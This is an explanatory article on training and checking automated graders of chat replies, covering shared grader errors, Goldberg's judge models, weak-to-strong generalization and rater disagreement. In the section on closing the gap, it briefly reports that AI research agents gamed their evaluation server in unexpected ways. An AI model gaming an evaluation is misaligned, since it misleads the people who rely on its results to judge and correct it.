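Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven panels with ordered levels. Noisy human ratings alone can produce this gap, so it doesn't prove that the graders made the same mistakes. Suppose each grader has a correlation of 0.9 with the true scores, and their errors are independent. Their correlation with one another is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the human ratings have a reliability of only 0.3, each grader's correlation with them is 0.9 × √0.3 = 0.49.

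The researchers also tested for shared mistakes more directly. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each panel, 84 in all, and found that 242 of the three language models' 252 answers (96.0%) repeated Jev's error. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. That rate is high because the graders share habits such as scoring too low. The observed rate was much higher still, which shows that the graders also tend to go wrong on the same items.

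The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. Asking them to reason for longer didn't help. Neither did switching to more expensive models from the same companies, which repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors.

Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels. The data include several raters' judgments for 72 of Jev's 84 errors, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of those. Good graders would all contradict a wrong label in the same way. This explanation is much weaker for the other ten, where the raters were unanimous. The 96.0% therefore probably includes both mistakes that the graders share and cases where they were arguably right.

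Alexander avoided this problem by planting the mistakes. The experiment used seven copies of one successful data science project, each with a different fault, and seven graders marked every copy three times. The original averaged 95%. The copy with a false result in its headline and the copy whose data tests checked nothing both averaged 92%. Only invented data lowered the score by much. Six of the graders gave that copy zero, as the rubric required, but Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. The rubric may have allowed only small deductions for some of the other faults, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 4.5 gave the copy with the false headline full marks.

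### Two-stage grading

When graders make the same mistakes, a service gains less by combining them. In two-stage grading, a cheap grader scores everything and passes the cases it is unsure about to a more expensive one. Jev looks well suited to the first stage. It made all its judgments in Rao and Callison-Burch's study in 29 seconds for 6.3 cents, while Gemini took nearly 16 minutes and cost about $20, or 325 times as much. Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, and DeepSeek 66 times as much. Despite its lower cost, Jev was significantly more accurate than the language models in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four.

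Jev's confidence also helped predict its errors on most panels. But when the researchers simulated two-stage grading with Jev and the inexpensive language models, it never beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 percentage points. That figure is optimistic, because they chose the confidence threshold using the same labels they tested it on. When they chose the threshold on half of the items and tested it on the other half, the largest gain in the main experiment was 1.5 points. On six of the nine panels, two-stage grading did worse than the best single grader.

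A two-stage system can beat its second grader only on cases where the first grader is confident and right but the second would be wrong. No panel with ordered levels had more than 14 such cases. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models usually made the same mistake, so sending them those cases would have changed little. Taking the middle score from several graders didn't clearly help either.

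On seven of the nine panels, two-stage grading that started with Jev could match the best language model for less than half the cost. To gain accuracy, a service would need a second grader with different weaknesses from the first. Human raters are the obvious candidates, and Texas already sends them the exam answers that its scoring engine grades with low confidence.

### What agreement can and cannot show

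A grader can agree closely with human raters and still be wrong, because agreement also rises when both make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20 of 100 chats the assistant confidently gives the wrong refund date, and the raters, who haven't checked the policy, pass them all. If two graders score the other 80 chats identically, one that checks the policy and fails these 20 will have an agreement rate 20 points lower than one that passes them, even though its scores are more accurate.

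Low agreement can mean that the grader is poor or that the raters are too inconsistent for any grader to match. A second set of independent ratings helps distinguish the two.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If a grader agrees with raters on 96% of ordinary chats but misses every dangerous one, and 2% of chats are dangerous, its overall agreement is still 94%. Average scores can hide bad answers too. When Meiklejohn and colleagues used their grader on 40,500 answers from 18 language models, the average score was 82%, but 14% of answers scored below 65%. When asked about removing spyware, most models didn't warn that removing it suddenly could provoke a violent partner. The grader's correlation of 0.85 with experts covers good and bad answers together, so it doesn't show how often the grader would miss an omission like that.

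## Can the copy be more accurate than the raters it copies?

A model fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than that person, even if it is never trained on correct answers. People apply their own standards inconsistently, and the model removes that inconsistency. The gain is usually small, and it can disappear if the standard is wrong or if the model is compared with a panel of raters instead of one. Language models may gain more, because they have already learned things the raters don't know.

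### Goldberg's psychologists

The classic version of the argument is in Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). A clinician "has his days", Goldberg wrote. Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same person to judge the same case differently on different occasions. This random error can only make the judgments less accurate, so a formula that captured the clinician's strategy without the error should do better than the clinician.

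Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could measure each psychologist's accuracy as the correlation between their ratings and the diagnoses.

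For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. The psychologists' average validity was 0.28, and their models' average was 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 had higher validity than the psychologist they were fitted to, and the other four were lower by at most about 0.01.

The models also held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted them to 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, 79% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When he used only 86 patients for fitting, 72% were more accurate.

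### The lens model equation

Goldberg used the lens model equation to work out when a model will beat the judge it copies. The equation compares two linear regressions on the same information, here the 11 test scores. One predicts the judge's ratings and the other predicts the truth, here the diagnoses. The table defines the equation's four terms and gives their values for the typical psychologist and for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings.

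| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Correlation between the two regressions' predictions | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re | Correlation between the truth and the regression that predicts it | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | Correlation between the ratings and the regression that predicts them | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |

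To derive the equation, put the ratings and the diagnoses on scales with a standard deviation of 1. Each then splits into a part that its regression predicts and a remainder. For the ratings, the predicted part has a standard deviation of Rs and the remainder has one of √(1 − Rs²). For the diagnoses, the figures are Re and √(1 − Re²). A regression's remainder is uncorrelated with the test scores, so it is also uncorrelated with either set of predictions. The correlation between ratings and diagnoses therefore has only two sources, the two predicted parts and the two remainders:

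judge's validity = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The second term covers valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean more together than separately.

The model of the judge keeps only the predicted part of the ratings. It loses the second term, but it follows its own formula perfectly, so Rs becomes 1:

model's validity = G·Re

Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

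advantage = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first term is the accuracy that the judge loses by departing from a consistent formula. The second is the accuracy that the model loses because some of those departures were right. For the typical psychologist,

advantage = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.072 − 0.046 ≈ 0.03

So the psychologists did have some insight that their models missed, but their inconsistency cost them more.

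With the best possible weights, a formula using the same 11 scores would have had a validity of 0.46. The typical model reached only 0.31 because it copied the psychologists' weights, which were wrong (G was 0.68 instead of 1). Correct weights would have added another 0.15 to the 0.03 gained from consistency. But finding them requires diagnoses, and Goldberg's method was meant to work without diagnoses.

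### One rater or a whole panel

The model's advantage vanished when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a validity of 0.35, and a model fitted to it had 0.33. With the values from the last column of the table,

advantage = 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11 − 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.036 − 0.052 ≈ −0.02

Averaging had already cancelled much of the psychologists' inconsistency, so the model had less to remove. Insight also made up a larger share of what the model did remove, as shown by the rise in C from 0.08 to 0.13.

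Suppose the chat service has several people rate each of 1,000 chats and trains a grader on the averages. The grader may be more accurate than a single rater, but it probably won't be more accurate than the panel. The service still gains by training on many raters, since the model of the average did better than the typical psychologist (0.28) and the typical model of a single psychologist (0.31). A whole panel also can't read a million chats, so a grader nearly as accurate as the panel is a good substitute.

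A smaller panel's average ratings may still contain inconsistency that a model can remove. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a University of Oregon admissions committee in which five people typically rated each applicant. A model of their average ratings predicted students' later success better than the average ratings did, though the comparison covered only about 20 students.

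A neural network may also keep some of the insight that Goldberg's formulas lost, because it can learn how features work together. It cannot keep insight that depends on information missing from its input.

### Are the raters' weights worth copying?

Goldberg's result might mean that the models had distilled the psychologists' expertise, or that any consistent formula using sensible cues (the pieces of information available to the judge) might have done as well. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared these explanations using formulas with random weights. Each formula put the cues on a common scale and counted each one in the right direction, so that higher test scores helped an applicant, but the size of each weight was random. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 such formulas for each of five studies. The table shows average correlations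 with the truth.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
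| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights overall, and equal weights did better in all five studies. The judges therefore contributed mainly by knowing which cues mattered and in which direction. Precise weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

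The owner of a learned rubric can check whether its fitted weights help by scoring the same items with equal weights on every criterion. The fitted weights will usually predict the raters' scores better, because they were fitted to those scores. But if equal weights predict real outcomes just as well, such as whether customers got their refunds, the ratings have added little beyond the choice of criteria. Dawes also suggests having at least 15 to 20 observations per criterion before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones, which means 150 to 200 rated chats for a rubric with ten criteria. Equal weights are still a poor choice when one criterion should dominate, since a chat that gives dangerous advice could score 90% by meeting the other nine criteria.

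Dawes concludes that people are better at picking out and coding information than at combining it. In one study, expert doctors described features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did. A service may therefore learn more by asking raters about specific criteria than by asking for an overall score, especially if it can check some of their answers against outcomes.

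### How often the model wins

Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping". *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the largest review, covered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The judges had an average validity of 0.55, and their models averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when the judges were less consistent or less experienced. However, most of the tasks came from laboratories, and many used only two or three cues. The review also calculated the models' validity as G·Re instead of testing every model on new cases, which probably makes the models look somewhat better than they were.

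Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, chose tasks closer to real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. Over 52 tasks, the models' average advantage was 0.07, and on ten tasks they had none. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. The difference between novices and experts is uncertain, because experts gained more than novices in a subset of the studies corrected for measurement error.

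For a chat service, the most relevant tasks are probably the four in which the "truth" was somebody's judgment. The models' average advantage over the judges on those tasks was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.25. So there is little evidence on whether models beat judges when quality is partly a matter of opinion.

### Wrong rules and broken legs

Applying a rule consistently doesn't help when the rule is wrong. Armstrong found that models beat experts in eight of 11 studies, tied in two and lost in one. In the study where the model lost, interviewers rated more than 26,000 conscripts to the Israeli army. Their ratings predicted later disciplinary problems slightly better than models of those ratings did, with correlations of 0.230 and 0.216. The interviewers had given conscripts credit for independence, which Armstrong saw no reason to connect with good discipline, and the models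 included that credit every time.

In an older example, from 1917, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn and fitted a model to a typical expert. The model closely matched the expert's ratings but correlated only weakly with actual yield. It showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In the lens model equation, G is negative when a judge's formula points in the wrong direction, and applying the formula more consistently then makes the predictions worse. Armstrong notes that journal reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so researchers who have made one are better off with inconsistent reviewers.

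A model can also fail because it leaves out a rare but decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who collected the ratings that Goldberg analysed, called such facts "broken leg cues". In Armstrong's example, a formula based on past races may favour a horse that has just broken its leg, even though anybody at the track can see that it won't win.

Suppose a customer mentions that they need a refund to pay for insulin, and the assistant cheerfully tells them to wait ten days. A human rater would probably recognize this as a bad reply, but a grader's training set of 1,000 ordinary chats may not include a similar case. A language model would process the sentence about insulin, which a formula based on length and politeness would ignore, but training may have led it to give such sentences little weight. Such chats are rare, so these errors would barely lower the grader's overall agreement with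 human raters.

Staff could override the grader in such cases, but people can be too quick to think they have found an exception. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it "made obvious errors". The formula had a validity of 0.44 on the 861 patients, while the best of the 29 psychologists had 0.39. A service could limit overrides to a short list of serious facts, such as a medical emergency, and check later whether the overrides improved the scores.

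### When the model has learned more than its supervisor

Goldberg's models had nothing to work with except 11 test scores and one person's ratings. A language model has already learned a great deal from its training text, so the ratings may only need to show it what task to perform. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human raters:

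1. They fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling on what the student could achieve.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

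performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Goldberg's typical model recovered about a sixth on the same measure, with the best formula's 0.46 as the ceiling.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. But on the task closest to grading chats, predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people preferred, the students usually recovered only about a tenth. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the same design.

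The students also copied mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student repeats its errors on at least 15% of them. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

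In another experiment, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping their accuracy the same. When the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes, the student improved on it very little. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student removed these and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor. Goldberg's models had similarly removed the psychologists' day-to-day inconsistency but kept their wrong weights.

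### Which errors the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of this for linear models. In the simplest case, the supervisor's squared error has a part that the student can reproduce and a part that it can't:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor

The floor is the error the student would make even if it trained on correct answers. The student is therefore more accurate than its supervisor when the filtered part of the supervisor's error is larger than the floor. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5, and the student's error is 3 if it can't reproduce most of that error and 6 if it can.

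A chat grader mostly filters out the errors a rater makes from tiredness on Friday afternoon, because the transcript contains no sign of the tiredness. It inherits a rater's preference for long replies, because the length of each reply is visible in the transcript. A service choosing between two equally accurate raters should therefore prefer the one whose mistakes depend less on what is in the transcript.

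Other theoretical work finds that the type of error matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses a simplified model of a neural network to study whether a student's error can shrink faster than its teacher's as the data grows. If the teacher's error comes mainly from variance (chance differences in its training data) and the teacher is not already optimally tuned, a well-tuned student's error can always shrink faster. If the teacher's error comes mainly from bias, this is possible only in some settings. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show that under their assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that can't be eliminated, even if a model refines the labels first.

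### Attempts to close the gap

Burns and colleagues got better results by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI's *Weak to Strong* later tested several methods, and only a version of this method showed possible signs of consistent improvement. The method makes sense for questions that have a correct answer and that the student can probably already answer. It is riskier for judging whether a reply was polite enough, because the model's own standard could replace the one the service hired raters to provide.

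*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a supervisor model's hidden states to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student on the labels predicted to be correct. Human raters have no hidden states, so a service would need another way to identify trustworthy ratings.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a chat dataset. AI agents running on Claude then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. But the agents could use a server that evaluated their attempts, and a service without correct answers could not evaluate its attempts this way. Anthropic also says in its technical report that the agents gamed the evaluation in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement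 did not carry over to a production model.

### Finding out whether the grader is better

Agreement with the raters can't show whether a grader is more accurate than they are. Goldberg could tell because he had the diagnoses, but a service may have only ratings and unrated chats.

Li and Cai show that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to tell whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. They construct two possible worlds in which the supervisors' labels and all the unlabelled data are identical, but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor in one world and less accurate in the other. Telling the worlds apart requires correct answers, but a service may not need many. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed to choose how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many supervisors there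 are and how their labels differ, not on the size of the student. For the refund chats, it could be enough to check a modest random sample of customers' accounts to see whether the promised money arrived.

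## What is lost when judgments are reduced to scores?

A score records how good a rater thought a chat was, but not why, or whether another rater would have said the opposite.

### The same average

Averaging raters' scores hides how much they disagree. Suppose five raters each give one chat 3 out of 5, while another chat gets 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The averages are similar, at 3.0 and 3.4, but the standard deviations are 0 and 2.0, because the raters disagreed about the second chat and none of them thought it was middling. A grader that predicts average ratings can't show this disagreement, however many chats people rate.

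Majority voting loses even more information than averaging. If 40% of raters object to a certain kind of reply every time they see it, their view gets 40% of the weight in an average but none in a majority vote. A grader trained on the majority votes therefore learns to score those replies as if no one had objected.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement. In one example from the competition, four people used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, is more than two points away from every answer.

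### Error or a different view?

Some disagreement between raters is random error, and having each rater score the same interactions again shows how much. If two raters had the same standard and were prone to the same lapses, they would disagree with each other about as often as each disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Any further disagreement must come from lasting differences between them.

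A lasting disagreement between raters can still come from a mistake, such as the belief that store credit counts as a refund. But two raters who both know the policy may disagree about whether a cheerful tone is kind or insulting to a customer who has lost money, and no fact will settle that. A rater who has been the target of a particular insult may also recognise it when four colleagues don't. In that case the minority is right, and averaging dilutes the best-informed rating.

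In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) studied a dataset in which 17,280 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 online comments from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. A model that made one prediction per comment missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding raters' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61.

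Knowing who the rater is can't help predict random error, so much of the disagreement reflected lasting differences, more between individuals than between groups. Some people give higher numbers than others, so these weren't necessarily differences in values. Gordon and colleagues note that just adding a fixed offset for each rater makes a standard model far more accurate.

### Predicting the whole distribution

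A grader can preserve disagreement by predicting what share of raters would give each score. For the contested chat, it should predict that 40% of raters would give a 1 and 60% would give a 5.

LeWiDi-2025 scores such predictions on ordered scales by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the real distribution. If a grader puts all its probability on a 3 for the contested chat, all of it has to move two levels, so the distance is 2.0. If it predicts half 1s and half 5s, only 10% has to move, by four levels, so the distance is 0.4. Both predictions have an average of 3.0, so a test that compared only averages would rate them equally good.

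Two of the 15 teams that submitted predictions had language models predict each rater's label from that person's past labels, then pooled the predictions into a distribution (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025; *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025). Ignatev and colleagues found the results competitive. This approach needs several ratings from each person, and the competition's training data had about 30 per rater for sarcasm and 400 for paraphrases.

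Checking whether a particular chat is contested also takes many raters. If opinion is evenly split between two scores, five raters will still all agree one time in 16. Even an accurate prediction of how scores will be distributed doesn't show who disagrees. A prediction that 40% of raters will find a comment toxic could mean that the objectors are scattered across groups, or that they include nearly everyone in the group the comment insults.

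### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the owner of a grader choose whose ratings it predicts. The owner specifies a jury, usually of twelve, by choosing individual raters or giving descriptions such as "woman" or "conservative" for its seats. For each new comment, the grader predicts how every eligible rater would score it. It then draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median of these averages.

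Suppose women would rate a comment 2 on average and men 0.5, and the site removes any comment that averages above 1 (the numbers are invented). A jury of six women and six men gives it an average of (6 × 2 + 6 × 0.5) / 12 = 1.25, so the site removes it. With three women and nine men, the average is 0.875, and the comment stays.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, and using the juries changed 14% of the decisions. This shows that the decisions depend on who the raters are, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

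Modelling individual raters also made errors more even across groups. The standard model's predictions were off by 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, while the jury model's were off by 0.62 and 0.65. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the jury model's predictions of the average rating were off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. But the jury model used information about which ten people had rated each comment, which a service that wants the opinion of raters in general wouldn't have.

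The method needs a lot of data, in this case more than half a million ratings, along with personal details such as raters' race and politics. Small groups remain a problem because the model relies partly on what it has learned from other raters. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example. Somebody also has to pick the jury, and could pick one that gives convenient answers. An ordinary grader also depends on a choice of jury, because it learns from whoever happened to rate the training data, and 74% of the raters in this dataset were White.

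### A rubric for each person

A grader can also apply a different standard for each user. The main obstacle is that most people will rate only a few items. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) therefore fits a weighted sum to each of several hundred raters' scores for images and uses the average weights as a first guess for a new person. The new person's ratings then move the weights away from the average, mostly in directions in which the earlier raters differed from one another.

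For a single weight, the calculation is an average in which more certain estimates count for more. Suppose other raters' weights on bright colours average 2 with a variance of 1, and a new person's ten ratings suggest a weight of 4 with an error variance of 3. The combined estimate is

(2/1 + 4/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 2.5

With 100 ratings, the error variance falls to 0.3 and the estimate rises to 3.5.

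The table shows how well the predictions ranked new images, as an average correlation with each person's own ratings.

| Ratings used | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the person | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| 100 from the person | 0.606 | 0.554 |
| Other people's only | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| Other people's and 10 from the person | 0.648 | 0.532 |
| Other people's and 100 from the person | 0.676 | 0.627 |

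For photographs, other people's ratings predicted a person's taste better than 100 of that person's own ratings did, and adding ten personal ratings barely improved the prediction. People's tastes in art differ more, so adding ten personal ratings helped considerably. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that their method pulls predictions towards majority taste and works least well for people unlike any of the earlier raters.

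Personal standards can also be written as criteria. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, infer a rubric from each person's past writing, without using any ratings. They train the model that writes the rubrics to find criteria that the person's own text meets and imitations fail. For product reviews, the person's real text met every criterion 93.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best imitation. The largest gap was for Reddit posts, at 84.8% against 77.0%. A rubric learned this way describes how somebody writes, which may not be how they would rate. For example, a customer who sends curt messages may still want a polite reply.

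A chat service could weight brevity according to each customer's taste, but whether a refund date is correct doesn't depend on taste. The service would still have to combine the personal scores into a monthly figure, and averaging over chats would give the most weight to the customers who contact it most often.

### Asking about facts or about rules

The question raters answer also affects what a grader learns. A website could ask raters whether a comment contains obscene language, then have software remove every comment that does. Or it could show them the rule against obscenity and ask whether the comment breaks it. Logically, both methods should give the same results.

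Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with invented rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features. A dog broke the pet rule, for instance, if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. There were 2,000 images or comments for each rule, and every item went through two kinds of labelling:

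- **Descriptive:** 20 people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person said yes to any feature.
- **Normative:** 20 other people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then marked the features that justified their verdict.

People who judged directly whether a rule was broken found fewer violations than the descriptive raters did. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly for 37.8% of meals, and for 63.3% of the meals on which the descriptive raters had often disagreed.

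Part of the gap could come from combining three answers, since one mistaken "yes" is enough for a violation. If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging the rule. Telling descriptive raters the context, such as whether the clothes were for an office or school, didn't close the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

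Models trained on descriptive labels were worse at predicting people's verdicts than models trained on normative labels, and they found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

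Descriptive labels suit a website that only needs to count obscene comments. But a chat service that fails every chat with a "no" on any criterion may fail more chats than its raters would if asked for a verdict. The gap may be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present.

### Standards that change during grading

Raters can change their standard as they work. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers grade a language model's lists of well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and also reinterpreted their existing ones. Two, for example, had required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to require it only of most items. One of these two also gave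 bad grades to answers they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It creates a problem for any grader trained on the ratings. If raters score store-credit chats 2 in their first week and 4 in their second, a grader trained equally on both weeks predicts 3, which matches neither standard.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the developers' criteria would stop changing with more time, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It does not establish whether they had discovered what they cared about or were reacting to those particular outputs.

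Repeated ratings are a more direct test. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their ratings was 0.59. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the uncertainty range was −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. There was also no significant change in how much weight the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that scientists are inconsistent than that their standards moved in one direction.

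Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted a grader to the first ratings and used it to choose new AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After the researchers subtracted the rise in the repeated idea's score, the change was −0.16, with an error range of −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest improvement is still possible.

A rater's standards may also drift between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers and unknowingly saw 80 of them twice. One person gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80, and the other to 67. One of the two called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, although the rate was steady within each batch.

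A change of raters can look like a change in quality. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers' scores for an AI system that conducts job interviews. When a stricter reviewer joined, the upward trend in the raw scores flattened. Both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches, and their scores on those batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. After correcting for this difference, they found that the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. The correction assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant, so if both had become more lenient, that would also have looked like improvement.

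### The missing reasons

A rater might give 2 out of 5 both to a polite chat with the wrong refund date and to a rude chat with the right one. Even if a grader predicts both scores perfectly, the service can't learn from them whether to correct its information or its tone.

Scoring each criterion separately recovers some of the difference, since one chat would score badly on accuracy and the other on courtesy. But the criteria cover only the problems somebody thought to list. In the chat about the customer who needed a refund to buy insulin, the reply could be accurate and courteous and still deserve a 2. Raters can mention anything in a comment, and Feedback-to-Rubrics used comments to identify which criterion needed revising. But comments can also miss problems, since a rater who writes "rude" may not have checked the date.

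The same words can also stand for different standards. Two developers in a study by Shankar and colleagues had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet said "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while the other wanted the model to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second developer's grades.

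Judges can agree much less on reasons than on verdicts. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), automatic judges agreed fairly well on whether an AI agent had failed by using the wrong fact in place of the right one. They agreed barely more than chance on why it had used the wrong fact, with a kappa between 0.00 and 0.09. People explaining their own ratings may do better, but matching scores don't show that their reasons match. Two raters might both give a reply a 2, one because it was too long and the other because it left something out. Kappa and QWK count that as perfect agreement, even though adding the missing material would address the second rater's complaint and make the first rater's worse.

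## How do raters' errors pass into the model?

A grader fitted to ratings learns the errors it can predict from the items it scores. The other errors mostly average out. The "true score" of classical test theory includes any bias that raters share, so separating that bias from quality splits a rating into three parts:

rating = quality + systematic error + random error

Suppose the chat service's raters rate fluent but wrong answers half a point too high. Such an answer deserves a 2, so its ratings centre on 2.5, and random error gives them a standard deviation of 1. The table shows where the average rating will fall 95% of the time.

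| Ratings of fluent, wrong answers | Likely range of their average |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.48 to 2.52 |

The average of 25 ratings could by luck come close to the correct score of 2, but the average of 10,000 almost certainly won't. So with more ratings, the grader only learns the extra half point more precisely.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated random and systematic errors in raters' scores. The system combined the scores of several automatic judges to predict human ratings. When 30% of the training ratings contained random noise of about three points, its R² (the share of variation explained) stayed above 0.50. Raters who always scored up to two points too high or too low did more damage, as did raters who compressed the scale. When half of the ratings were distorted in these ways, R² fell below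 0.40. Because the two results involve different shares of bad ratings, they don't show exactly how much more damage the systematic errors did.

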